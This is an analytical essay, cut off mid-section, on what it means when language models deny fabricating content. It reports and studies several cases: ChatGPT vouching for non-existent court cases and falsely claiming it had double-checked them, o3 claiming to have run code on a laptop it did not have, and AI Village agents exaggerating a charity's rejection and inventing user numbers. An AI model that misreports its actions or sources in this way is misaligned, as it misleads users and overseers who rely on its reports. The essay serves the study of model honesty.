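# What it shows when a language model denies making things up

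## Recorded denials and how a model produces them

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build chat assistants on large language models, which are computer programs that continue text. These assistants sometimes cite court cases that no court decided or articles that nobody wrote, or describe calculations that never took place. People usually call this hallucination. Fabrication is a narrower term for content that a model presents as fact, or as something it did, and that matches no source, event or action. Suspicious users often ask the model whether it made the content up. A denial is the model's statement that it did not.

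Denials are one kind of self-report, a statement a model makes about itself, including its accuracy, confidence, knowledge and past actions. We give some weight to a person's denial of having invented a story partly because that person was at least present when the story took shape. It isn't obvious that anything similar holds for a language model.

### ChatGPT and the Varghese case

The best-documented denial comes from *Mata v. Avianca*, a federal lawsuit in New York. Roberto Mata alleged that a serving cart had struck his knee on an international flight. The airline moved to dismiss the claim as too late under the Montreal Convention, which governs liability on such flights. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted precedents for arguing that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the time limit. His firm's research service gave him little access to federal cases, so he used ChatGPT, which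 he took for "a highly sophisticated search engine". *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reprints the declaration in which he wrote this.

Judge Kevin Castel reconstructed the prompts in his *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023). Schwartz first asked ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy suspends the limitation period, and it gave general statements with no case law. He then typed requests such as "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases", and ChatGPT supplied cases. Six of the decisions his firm later filed do not exist. The leading one, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had a page reference in the Federal Reporter, a docket number and a panel of three real judges, one of whom sits on a different court. The page reference and docket number belong to two unrelated cases. The fake opinion begins with Susan Varghese's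 claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then switches to Anish Varghese's complaint about an overbooked flight from Bangkok.

Schwartz eventually questioned ChatGPT about the cases, and the AI Incident Database's copy of *A Lawyer's Filing "Is Replete with Citations to Non-Existent Cases"* (2023) reproduces the exchange. When he asked whether Varghese was a real case, ChatGPT said it was and repeated the citation. When he asked for its source, ChatGPT apologized for some earlier confusion and said that "upon double-checking" it had found that the case does "indeed exist" and is available on Westlaw and LexisNexis, the two big commercial databases of American law. He then asked whether the other cases were fake, and ChatGPT said they were real and available in the same two databases.

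The claim to have double-checked is the most interesting part of this. Castel had already noted in an order of May 2023 that neither Westlaw nor Lexis has the case, so a search of either would have come back empty. Either no check took place or the reply misreported its result, and nothing in the record points to a check. (The reply also fails to answer the question. Schwartz asked where the case had come from, and got two places where he could supposedly find it.)

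Schwartz also asked ChatGPT for the opinions themselves, first while he was writing the brief and again when the court ordered copies. Each time he received what looked like an excerpt, with a caption and legal analysis. The Varghese excerpt cited several other decisions that don't exist. The problem came to light when Avianca's lawyers could not find the cases in databases. In CBS News's *A lawyer used ChatGPT to prepare a court filing*, one of them, Bart Banino, said they had suspected a chatbot when they recognised none of the citations.

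The timing of Schwartz's questions to ChatGPT is in dispute. In May, he attached the screenshots to an affidavit as evidence that ChatGPT had "assured the reliability of its content", which suggests that he had asked before filing and had trusted the answer. In June, he declared that he had asked only after the judge's May order, when he already expected a false reply. Castel treated the change in his account as a sign of bad faith. The timing doesn't affect what ChatGPT produced, but it does affect what Schwartz used the denial for. By the June account, he was testing the program, and he took its confident "does indeed exist" as proof that it was answering "without regard for the truth".

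### o3 and its laptop

Schwartz's ChatGPT vouched for documents, but the fabrications that Transluce, a non-profit research lab, reported in April 2025 were about the model's own conduct. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* examined an OpenAI reasoning model, which writes out a long stretch of working, called a chain of thought, before it gives the visible reply. Human testers wrote some of the conversations, and automated investigators, which are other language models instructed to probe the target, held many more. The version of o3 they tested had no tool for running code.

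It nevertheless claimed to have run code, and Transluce counted 71 instances in which it said it had done so on its own laptop. One conversation involved modular arithmetic, which deals with remainders ($7^4 \bmod 5 = 1$, because 2,401 leaves 1 when divided by 5). With large numbers, such a calculation is tedious by hand but takes one line of code. The model gave a wrong result and presented it as the output of a program. When the user supplied the correct value, the model defended its own figure, and it later blamed the discrepancy on typing errors. Typing errors could explain the discrepancy only if the model had actually run the calculation, which it had not.

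The 71 cases show that this behaviour occurred in more than one conversation, but they can't be used to estimate how often it occurs, because the testers and investigators were looking for it.

Transluce offered several hypotheses about the cause. One is that training which rewards correct final answers also rewards guessing. Another is that a model which practised with a code tool during training keeps behaving like a tool user when the tool is gone. Both have some support, because OpenAI states in the system card for o3 and o4-mini (the safety document published with their release) that it trains these models with large-scale reinforcement learning on chains of thought. The hypothesis most relevant to denials is that o3 loses its reasoning between turns of a conversation. Transluce could not test these ideas directly, because outside testers see neither the model's weights nor its raw reasoning.

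### Two cases from September 2026

Newer systems still do this. On 3 September 2026, Luis Sánchez of the firm Toryx was preparing a paper on document-reading agents with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, running in Claude Code, which lets the model open files and run commands. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) reports that the model gave him accurate tables from his result files and, in the same responses and the same tone, three unsupported claims about the paper. The first misdescribed what one of his scripts did. The second was that the paper had no test built from questions that require many linked look-ups. The third was a ranked list of the attacks a hostile reviewer might make, which relied on a study structure the model had not verified.

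Sánchez noticed that the descriptions were inconsistent, pressed the model about this, and checked the source documents rather than rely on its assurances. About 51 minutes after its first false claim, the model admitted, "The tables were real; the fabrications were mine."

I would not put much weight on this case alone, and neither does Sánchez, who labels it a single observation. He is the only witness, his paper argues for the kind of claim-by-claim checking that the episode illustrates, and the transcript excerpts are available only to reviewers on request. The paper also doesn't print the assurances, so it documents the late admission better than the denial. Still, Fable 5 could have opened the script, so access to the evidence did not by itself prevent the fabrication. In its admission, the model also made a new claim about itself, that these "weren't errors of memory" but statements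 it had invented "to sound complete". Sánchez had no way to check that explanation comparable to checking the script.

The other September case is much simpler. A comedian who posts as Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many times the letter e appears in "seventeen". It answered three, but the correct count is four. Landymore (2026) recounts in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* that the system spelled the word correctly, letter by letter, and then announced three again. It kept doing this after Husk pointed out the fourth e, and after about five correct spellings it replied "Alright". When asked whether that meant it agreed, it answered "No, it's still three."

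In the same clip the system named GPT-6 as its underlying model. An OpenAI employee replied to Husk that the voice mode runs on an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass hard questions to a stronger one but had not done so here. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can't Beat This TikToker*, written the day after GPT-Live-1's release, describes an earlier clip in which the answer to the same question was two. Upworthy's *Comedian Husk asks his AI tutor how many 'E's are in 'seventeen'* describes another of his videos, in which an AI tutor claimed that he had cut it off before it could finish counting, when he had only nodded. These are comedy clips, and Husk presumably posts the ones that go wrong, but they are useful because anyone can check the facts in a few seconds.

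### From question to reply

Whether any of these statements is a lie depends partly on how the model produced it. Schwartz's question, "is varghese a real case", which came at the end of a long conversation, can serve as an example.

The model is trained in two phases. In pretraining, developers adjust its weights, which are billions of internal numbers, until it predicts the next piece of text well across an enormous collection of documents. In post-training, they turn this text predictor into an assistant by showing it examples of good replies and rewarding the replies that human raters or automatic checks prefer. In ordinary use, conversations do not change the weights.

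1. Software joins the whole conversation into one sequence: the operator's instructions, the user's messages, the model's earlier replies and the output of any tools. It then cuts the sequence into tokens, which are short words or fragments of words. A citation such as "925 F.3d 1339" becomes a handful of them.
2. For each token, at each of its many layers, the model computes a hidden state, a list of numbers, often thousands of them. Each layer builds its hidden states out of those from the layer below.
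3. From the hidden state at the last position in the top layer, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and goes round again until the reply is complete.

Attention, the part of the second step that matters most here, lets the hidden state at one position draw on those at earlier positions. At position $t$ the model computes a weight for every position $s$ up to and including $t$, and then forms a weighted sum:

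$$a_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})}, \qquad z_t = \sum_{s \le t} a_{t,s}\, v_s$$

The model computes the lists $q$, $k$ and $v$ by multiplying the hidden states of the layer below by fixed weights, and $d$ is the length of $q$ and $k$. When $a_{t,s}$ is large, position $t$ takes a lot of information from position $s$. So when the model processes the word "real" in Schwartz's question, it can draw heavily on the citation it produced many lines earlier.

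At no point in this procedure does the program consult a log of where a claim came from, and the tokens of an invented citation are the same kind of object as the tokens of a genuine one. With fixed weights, identical sequences of tokens produce identical hidden states and therefore identical probabilities for the reply, apart from small numerical noise. If Schwartz had given the entire conversation, including ChatGPT's answers, to a fresh copy of the same model as though it had just taken place, the probability of a "Yes" would have been the same. A model has to recover anything it can report about the origin of a claim from its weights and the sequence in front of it.

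This also helps explain the phrase "upon double-checking" in the Varghese reply. People write those words after checking something, and they usually give the result next. A program that has learned from such text can produce the phrase and then a fitting result, one token at a time, without doing a search. This is my interpretation, and no one has traced how that version of ChatGPT produced the reply.

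A model may still be able to register how a claim arose. Just before ChatGPT wrote "925", its probabilities may well have been spread over many volume numbers because the case was invented, whereas for a famous case they would probably have concentrated on one. The hidden states that lead up to those probabilities carry information about the spread, and later positions can access them through attention (all except the top layer's, which feeds only the choice of the next token). So a trace of the guesswork could remain available later in the conversation, invisible to anyone reading the text, and a later "yes" or "no" could depend on it. Whether the trace exists is an empirical question, and finding it wouldn't show that the reply uses it, which would have to be tested separately.

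Researchers often test for such traces with a probe, a simple classifier trained on hidden states to see whether they carry a given piece of information. A common measure of a probe is the AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose a probe for fabrication gives two invented citations scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and two genuine ones 0.5 and 0.2. Pairing each invented citation with each genuine one gives four pairs. The invented citation scores higher in three of them, so the AUC is 0.75.

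According to the hypothesis about lost reasoning, o3 makes up an account of how it got an answer because it no longer has access to its chain of thought. While o3 writes its visible reply, it can attend to all the tokens in that chain of thought. Before the next turn, the software drops those tokens from the sequence, and their hidden states are lost too. If a user then asks how o3 got its number, only the finished reply and the question remain. A natural continuation is a plausible story about how somebody gets such a number, for instance by running a few lines of Python.

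I find this persuasive as an account of false explanations in later turns. It explains less well why a model would claim to have run code in the same reply that its reasoning led up to, because none of that reasoning had been lost yet. It also doesn't explain why the model didn't answer that it had no record of its method, or that it had no tool to run code with.

### The world, the model's knowledge, the model's actions

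"I didn't make that up" can be a claim about the world (the case exists, the word has three e's), about the model's own knowledge (it had the answer and was not guessing), or about the model's own actions (it searched, ran the code, or read the file). The recorded statements fall roughly into these categories as follows.

| Statement | What it is about | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Varghese is a real case (ChatGPT, 2023) | The world | A legal database |
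| "Upon double-checking" (ChatGPT, 2023) | The model's actions | A record of searches |
| The code ran on a laptop (o3, 2025) | The model's actions | The tools available and the calls made |
| "It's still three" (ChatGPT voice, 2026) | The world | Counting |
| The underlying model is GPT-6 (ChatGPT voice, 2026) | The world | OpenAI's account of its product |
| The false claims were inventions "to sound complete" (Fable 5, 2026) | The model's knowledge, and a motive | Experiments on the model itself |

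A model can get its own product name only from its training or from instructions that the operator puts into the conversation, much as it gets the name of anything else. So the claim about GPT-6 belongs here, even though it is a self-report.

A model should find statements about its own actions the easiest to get right. When it searches the web or runs a program, the request and output normally enter the conversation as tokens it can attend to. If they are absent, the model usually didn't take the action. o3 had no code tool and no output from one, and that absence was available to it as evidence against its claim about the laptop. A missing record may be harder to notice than a line of text, and software that trims long conversations can remove genuine records. Even so, anyone with the full log can settle such a claim without a theory of how the model works.

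Statements about knowledge are harder to check, because no database records whether a model knew something or guessed it. One rough test is to ask the same question many times and see whether the answer changes. GPT-Live-1 gave the number of e's as two in one clip and three in another, which looks more like guessing than a consistent miscount, though two clips from different conversations prove little. The other approach is to examine the model's hidden states.

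One of the three can be true while another is false, even in the same sentence. If a model guesses a citation and the case happens to exist, "that case is real" is true but "I knew it" is false. If a model repeats an error that appeared thousands of times in its training text, it didn't make the error up in any ordinary sense, but the claim is still wrong. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) draws a related distinction. It argues that many supposed tests of honesty really measure accuracy, meaning whether a model's beliefs are correct, and introduces a dataset that scores the two separately. The cases above mostly concern the world and the model's actions, because users ask about these and outsiders can check them.

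## Lying, error, indifference to truth and confabulation

ChatGPT may have been lying when it falsely told Schwartz "yes", as many people who read the exchange would say. But a person could type the same answer after an honest mistake, without caring whether the case existed, or after unknowingly filling a gap in their memory. Each explanation requires something different inside the speaker.

### What each diagnosis requires

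Philosophers usually define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes so that someone else will believe it. For a model, "believing" here need only mean carrying the information that a claim is true or false in a form it can use in its replies. A model's denial that it made something up is then a lie only if the model carries the information that it did make it up, and gives the denial because of what the user will come to think. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) includes both belief and intention in its definition of deception by a language model and measures them separately. *Telling FIBS* (2026) leaves out intention and looks only for "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false in the context where it makes them.

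A model makes an honest error when it asserts a false claim because it believes the claim is true. A model that repeats a common error from its training text can later sincerely vouch for the claim.

Bullshit is used here in the technical sense that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced in his essay *On Bullshit* (1986). A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it, but a bullshitter pays no attention to it. Fisher (2024) gives the example of a politician who tells a town that its people make it wonderful, without knowing or caring whether they do, as long as the audience thinks he is sincere. Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* reprints a passage in which Frankfurt says that a bullshitter might not mislead anyone about the facts, but must try to deceive us about "his enterprise", meaning what he is up to. A model's denial would be bullshit if the truth of the matter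 played no part in producing it, even if the model contained the right answer.

Confabulation means producing a false account without intending to deceive and without noticing that it is false. It is close to honest error because the speaker is sincere. But an honest error usually comes from a misleading source, whereas a confabulator lacks the relevant information and produces a plausible story in its place.

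### The argument that ChatGPT is bullshit

The best-known defence of one diagnosis for everything a chatbot produces is *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), by the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater. Its main argument runs as follows:

1. An utterance is bullshit if the speaker is indifferent to whether it is true.
2. The makers of ChatGPT designed it to continue text in a way that passes for human writing. They did not design it to represent the world.
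3. ChatGPT either has intentions or has none.
4. If it has none, it has no intention to convey truths, and so it is indifferent to them.
5. If it has some, they follow its design, which aims at being convincing. Convincing text is often true, because people are right more often than chance, but the truth is then a by-product.
6. In both cases ChatGPT is indifferent to truth, so it produces bullshit.

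This conclusion concerns what Hicks, Humphries and Slater call soft bullshit, which involves no intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda. Hard bullshit does involve that intention, and they argue more tentatively that ChatGPT produces it too. They reason that developers arrived at the program by something like artificial selection, which gave it the function of imitating a human speaker. In their view, a function resembles an intention, so ChatGPT has something like an intention to pass for a being with beliefs. They admit that this step depends on disputed views about the mind.

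ChatGPT produces true and false sentences by the same process, so Hicks, Humphries and Slater hold that it is bullshitting even when it is right. By that argument, a true "I did not make that up" would be bullshit just as a false one would. That may be a reason to distrust both, but it doesn't explain why ChatGPT said Varghese was real.

Fisher accepts that chatbots resemble bullshitters, but she raises two doubts about the argument. Indifference may itself be an attitude, in which case a thing with no attitudes can't be indifferent. And if ChatGPT has no intentions, it may not count as a speaker, just as the wind doesn't say "shhh" when it blows through trees. She therefore proposes a definition that mentions no mental states. A system engages in "mindless bullshitting" when it answers a factual question without having assessed whether its answer is true.

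On this definition, a model can be bullshitting in one reply and not in the next. In October 2023 Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time the former British prime minister John Major fell into a pond, an event she had never heard of, and ChatGPT set the story at a garden party in the summer of 1992. In November it answered the same prompt by saying that no such incident was on record, though Fisher notes that other users still got false stories. A model that looks a claim up before answering is no longer bullshitting in her sense, even if it uses a poor source and gets the wrong result. ChatGPT claimed to have made such a check for Schwartz, but it had not.

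### Does training make a model indifferent?

The premise about design describes pretraining better than it describes the finished assistant. OpenAI asked the human raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to consider truthfulness as well as helpfulness. Developers of reasoning models also reward correct answers to problems that software can check. Hicks, Humphries and Slater derive a thing's function from the process that selected it. By that reasoning, if developers selected a model partly for correct answers, giving correct answers is part of its function. In *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, Routledge (2025) also approaches the question through theories of function, and argues that the bullshit critique has implausible implications and is incoherent in its broader aims.

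This objection is weaker for denials than for ordinary answers, though. A program that checks o3's modular arithmetic compares the final number with the known result, but doesn't check o3's claim that the number came from running code on a laptop. So training could make o3 quite responsive to truth in mathematics but hardly responsive to it when describing how it got its answers.

How a system works can also differ from what it was designed to do. A text predictor can more easily predict what knowledgeable people write if it has picked up some of what they know, so it might develop internal signals of truth that nobody set out to build. If those signals influence a reply, the system did not produce it without regard to truth, whatever its designers intended.

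In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this dependence. In their scenarios, a model acts as a shopping assistant with private information about the cheapest product, and the feature the customer wants is present, absent or unspecified. They compared the small open model Llama-3-8b before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. Before this training, the model claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8% of cases where it was absent and 20.9% where it was unspecified. Afterwards, the figures were 67.9% and 84.5%.

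The earlier figures count against the view that text predictors are always indifferent to truth, because the model's claims followed the supplied facts more often than not. The later figures show how much a reward can weaken the link between the model's claims and those facts.

To find out whether the training had also changed what the model believed, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions and read off the probability it gave to each answer. They concluded that it had become less committed to reporting the truth more than it had become confused about it. Their Bullshit Index expresses this as a number:

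$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model assigns to a statement in the multiple-choice test, $y$ is 1 if the model asserts the statement to the user and 0 if it denies it, and $r$ is the correlation between $p$ and $y$. An index near 0 means that the model's claims consistently follow its beliefs (sincerity) or consistently reverse them (which Liang and colleagues count as lying). An index near 1 means that its claims and beliefs are unrelated. The index rose by about 0.29 after training.

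Most liars, however, don't reverse everything they believe. A human shop assistant might give 50 products a 0.9 chance of having some feature and another 50 a 0.1 chance, then tell customers that 99 of the 100 have it, denying it only for one of the unlikely ones. The correlation between belief and claim is about 0.1, so the index is 0.90, even though the assistant may have told 49 deliberate lies to make sales. The trained model's false claims were also mostly what customers wanted to hear. A higher index therefore shows that claims were less closely related to beliefs, but it can't distinguish indifference from one-sided lying. The measure of belief is also questionable, since a multiple-choice answer is itself something the model produces when asked.

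### The Polite Liar

*The Polite Liar* (DeVilling, 2025) locates indifference to truth in the reward rather than in the model. It criticizes reinforcement learning from human feedback, the kind of post-training that rewards the replies human raters prefer. DeVilling argues that raters like fluent, complete answers and mark down "I don't know", so the system learns to assert things whether or not it has grounds for them. He calls the result "structural indifference". It doesn't require a speaker with an attitude toward truth, so Fisher's doubts about minds don't apply to it.

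DeVilling also separates calibration, the match between a model's confidence and the share of its answers that are right, from humility in how the model words its answers. Suppose a model is 70% confident in each of 50 trivia answers and gets 35 right. It is perfectly calibrated, but if all 50 answers read "The answer is X", users can't tell that 15 of them will be wrong. He proposes a ratio of expressed confidence to supporting evidence, which should be close to 1. ChatGPT's "upon double-checking" would score far above 1, although he concedes that nobody yet has a good way to measure the evidence.

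The most useful part of his paper for understanding denials is a short exchange in which a commercial model gave the time in Tokyo to the minute. When the user asked whether it was sure and pointed out that it had no real-time access, the model immediately agreed and apologised. DeVilling takes this to show that honesty requires prompting. Another reading is that the model agreed because the user had already supplied the correct answer and agreeing was polite. Schwartz gave ChatGPT no such hint, and it told him the case was real. A model trained to please could give both replies without using any information about how it produced its first answer. If so, an admission under pressure is no better grounded than a denial. Fable 5's confession to Sánchez has the same problem, since it also came after he had pressed it.

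*The Polite Liar* is a conceptual paper with no new data, and it overstates its case in places. DeVilling writes that human preferences for fluency, helpfulness and tone do not encode truth at all, but he also notes that Anthropic includes truthfulness among the principles it trains on. Raters notice some errors and miss others. A safer claim is that the reward for truth is weakest where raters can't check, as with a model's account of its own workings.

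### People who explain what they cannot see

Hicks, Humphries and Slater reject the word "confabulation" for chatbots, partly because it implies that something exceptional happens when the output is false. But the experiments on people suggest that confabulation doesn't require anything exceptional.

Surgeons have sometimes treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. After this operation, each half receives visual information only from the opposite side of the visual field, and speech usually depends on the left half. In *The Integrated Mind* (1978), Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux describe how they flashed a chicken claw to the left half of one patient's brain and a snowy scene to the right half, then asked him to pick matching pictures. His right hand chose a chicken, and his left hand, which the right half controls, chose a shovel.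 The left half, which produced his speech, had not received the snowy scene. When they asked him why he had chosen those pictures, he explained that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

Some people with a paralysed arm deny the paralysis, a condition called anosognosia. The neurologist V. S. Ramachandran offered such patients a small prize for a one-handed task or a bigger prize for a two-handed one. They tended to choose the two-handed task, so the denial affected their actions as well as their words. Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues (2008) placed a rubber hand where four patients with anosognosia would expect to see their own paralysed hand. The patients were more likely to claim that the motionless hand had moved when they had meant to move it than when they expected the experimenter to move it. Their intention to move seems to have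 outweighed the sight of the still hand.

Healthy people do something similar. In *Telling more than we can know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described laying out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asking 52 passers-by which was the best. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position, and virtually everyone denied that it had mattered when asked about it directly. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such situations explain their choices by applying common theories about why someone would choose a thing, not by observing the actual causes, and that outside observers with the same theories often give the same explanations. Critics have replied that position may have worked indirectly, for instance by affecting which pair people looked at last and judged best, in which case "better quality" was not a baseless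 answer.

If Nisbett and Wilson are right, the process that gives people false explanations also gives them true ones when the common theory happens to fit. Confabulation does not have to be a rare malfunction, so that objection to the word fails.

The resemblance to language models is closest where information is missing. The talking half of the patient's brain had not seen the snow, and o3 no longer has its earlier chain of thought when a user asks about it. Both give a reason that would explain the visible result. An outside observer could have given the same reason, just as a fresh copy of ChatGPT, given Schwartz's transcript, would have been equally likely to say "yes". Fotopoulou's experimental finding about people also resembles Transluce's untested guess that o3 reports running code because it practised with a code tool in training.

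The analogy is weaker on sincerity. Doctors have good reason to think that their patients mean what they say, because the patients gain nothing by the story and act on it even when that loses them a prize. With a model, post-training may have rewarded the false account directly, so the absence of an intent to deceive has to be established case by case. Ramachandran's test would be a reasonable template. A system that believes it has a laptop should plan differently from one that doesn't, and if it mentions the laptop only when someone questions its arithmetic, sincere belief looks less likely. The patients also have an injury to particular connections or regions, which explains why the story appears where it does, whereas a language model invents things without any such damage.

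### Trying the diagnoses on three cases

*Telling FIBS* distinguishes falsehoods that the transcript alone can show the model knew were false from those that would require looking inside the model. The Varghese denial is of the second kind. ChatGPT may have had some internal trace of having guessed the citation and said "yes" anyway. It may instead have treated its own earlier text, with its docket number and three judges, as evidence that the case existed, which would make the answer an honest error based on a very bad source. Or the answer may have come from a habit of reassuring users. "Upon double-checking" looks most like confabulation, since it describes an action that probably never happened. A single reply can contain more than one of these.

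The o3 transcript goes further, showing that the model had no tool for running code. Someone who claims to have driven to work but owns no car is probably not mistaken. But *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that language models readily play characters, and that it is unclear whether a false statement made in character should count as strategic deception. The training text for o3 includes many programmers describing what they ran on their own machines, so the model could have been continuing in that voice without aiming to hide that it had no tool.

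The agents in the AI Village are a harder case still. The Village is a long-running project where AI agents, each with its own computer and internet access, share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes what happened when their goal was to reduce global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits, and the Claude agents emailed charities about it. One charity, Heifer International, answered, turning the agents down in separate replies to Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

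Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that Heifer International's polite refusal "shows they read and reviewed our tool". It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool, which it called "social proof". The claim grew over dozens of emails. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and Opus 4.1 eventually described it as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally".

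These cases involve false claims rather than denials, but they are unusually well documented. Tekofsky found no statement of an intent to lie or exaggerate in the agents' chains of thought. She did find that Opus 4.1's memory notes, which the software includes in every prompt, contained both the rejection and Sonnet 4.5's claim about social proof. The rejection suggests that Opus 4.1 knew the emails were false, while Sonnet 4.5's message suggests that it had picked up a mistake from another agent. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* lists this problem, that a context may lead a model to lie or may simply change what it believes. Later, when the agents were promoting a puzzle game, Claude Sonnet 3.7 invented user numbers, and its reasoning contained only "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance". That reasoning includes a purpose for the figures but no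 thought about whether they were true, which is about as close to Frankfurt's description as a written record can get.

The right diagnosis may also change over time. Tekofsky suspects that o3 invents placeholder data, such as a user name, and that the note marking the data as invented is lost when the software compresses o3's memory. If so, a later claim that the data are real would be an honest error about something o3 had made up.

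The visible text is compatible with several diagnoses in all three cases. These internal facts would separate them:

| Question about the model | Lie | Honest error | Bullshit | Confabulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What does it hold about the claim when it replies? | That it is false | That it is true | Anything, or nothing | Nothing that marks it as false |
| What produces the reply? | The belief it will create in the user | What the model holds | Something unrelated to truth, such as approval | A plausible story in place of missing information |
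| What happens if deceiving the user no longer pays? | The model tells the truth | It repeats the error | It gives whatever reply now suits | It repeats the story |

Checking whether a denial goes along with a belief is not enough to identify a lie. A guilty liar and an innocent person both say "I didn't do it", so the denial is the same whatever the speaker believes. But the liar will tell the truth once they have no reason to hide it.

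An experimenter could test some of this without examining the model's internals. They could rerun Opus 4.1 with the same notes but without Sonnet 4.5's message. If the exaggerations disappeared, the message had probably misled it. If they remained, the experimenter could tell Opus 4.1 that its success no longer depended on impressing anyone. If its emails then became accurate, that would suggest it had been able to use the rejection all along.

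## What having a model of reality would require

Calling a denial a lie or an honest error assumes that the model holds some information about how things are. Many people who watch a chatbot vouch for a fake court case conclude that it holds none and only produces text resembling what informed people write. Researchers debate this using the term "world models". The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the question contested and cites Yann LeCun, who thinks that systems that generate one token after another lack such models in principle. By contrast, *From Tokens to States* (2026) classes language models as a restricted kind of world model. Part of the disagreement is about what the term means.

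### Three conditions

The psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that animals carry a small-scale model of external reality in their heads, which lets them try out actions before taking them. Five years later, Edward Tolman showed that rats which had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked, which they could not have done if they had only memorised a series of turns.

Such a rat meets three conditions. Its brain contains a structure that corresponds to the maze, meaning that relations between parts of the structure match relations between places. The rat uses this structure when it chooses a path. If someone blocks a corridor, the structure changes to fit. *World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) applies the first two conditions to neural networks under their philosophical names, structural isomorphism and exploitation. All three conditions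 come in degrees, and a system can meet them for one subject and fail them for another.

Having a model of reality requires more than storing sentences. Suppose a program has to identify which of two cities is further north. Covering every pair of 100 cities would take 4,950 stored sentences, and none of them would help with a new city. A program that stores 100 latitudes can answer the same questions, and it needs only one more number to compare a new city with the rest. Correcting one wrong latitude can fix up to 99 answers at once, whereas each wrong sentence has to be corrected separately.

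Predicting text well isn't enough either. Vafa, Chen and colleagues show this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) with a variant of Connect Four. Players drop discs into seven columns, each of which holds 1,000, until every column is full. A program that picks columns at random has no information about the board, yet its move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

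Users can sometimes test whether a model corrects itself, which requires that good evidence change its answers more than bad evidence does. ChatGPT's voice mode failed such a test when its own correct spellings of "seventeen" did not change its count. Giving in at once, as the model did in DeVilling's Tokyo exchange, isn't correction either, because the model might also have given in to a mistaken user.

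### The argument from false denials

The sceptic's case against language models can be set out as follows:

1. A system with a model of reality could tell what it knows from what it invents.
2. A language model that falsely denies fabricating cannot tell what it knows from what it invents.
3. So such a language model has no model of reality.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but both premises are doubtful.

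The first premise treats knowing facts and knowing where one's claims came from as the same thing. Most people know that Canberra is the capital of Australia but have no idea when they learned it. Similarly, James Rennell's 1798 map of West Africa includes a range called the Mountains of Kong, which does not exist. A captain could still have used the map's coastline, but nothing in the drawing shows which parts are based on surveys and which part is conjecture.

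A system's own outputs are part of reality, so a model of reality that omits their origin is incomplete. But this shows only that the system lacks a model of how it produces text. That gap could still cause errors on other subjects. A system that treats its own guesses as if they were documents will correct the wrong things, which may be what happened when ChatGPT vouched for Varghese by relying on its own citation.

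The second premise is that if a model fails to say something, it has failed to register it. But when a hostage reads out a prepared statement without saying that it is false, we don't infer that he believes it. Post-training can similarly make a model's reply differ from what it has registered, without any fear or intention on the model's part. Opus 4.1's emails about Heifer International may be an example, since the charity's refusal was in the model's prompt.

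Experiments on other tasks have found the same gap. Lepori and colleagues (2026) found that language models can build a representation from material in the prompt and then fail to use it. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) reports that a few worked examples can get models to use such a representation. If so, the models already had the structure when they failed. Whether a model registers that it is making something up is a separate empirical question, and the answer depends on signals such as familiarity.

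A model's denial that it made something up doesn't show that it grasps the difference between truth and invention, though some users reason that it must. Such denials are common in the text that models learn from. A program that added "I did not make this up" to everything it printed would be right whenever the material was genuine, and like the random Connect Four player, it would need no information to do this. Better evidence would be a model's ability to sort cases, for example by calling Sherlock Holmes an invention and Arthur Conan Doyle a real person, but even that would show only that it can apply the distinction to famous names. Its denial would be worth little unless it could also apply the distinction to a citation it had produced a minute earlier.

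### A board inside a network

The clearest evidence that predicting sequences can produce a model of the thing behind them comes from Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each new disc flips any lines of enemy discs that it encloses. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, on game records. These were only lists of squares, with an arbitrary token for each of 60 squares. They didn't include the rules, the colours or the fact that there was a board.

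After training on 20 million random legal games of Othello, the model's top choice for the next move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Li and colleagues showed that it had not simply memorised games by training another copy without any games that begin with one of the four possible opening moves. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read the state of each square (empty, black or white) from the hidden states. The best probe was wrong for 1.7% of squares, while a probe on an untrained network was wrong for about 26%. This is evidence of structure. To test for use, Li and colleagues edited the hidden states so that the probe would read a slightly different board:

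$$x' = x - \alpha\, \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(p_\theta(x), B')}{\partial x}$$

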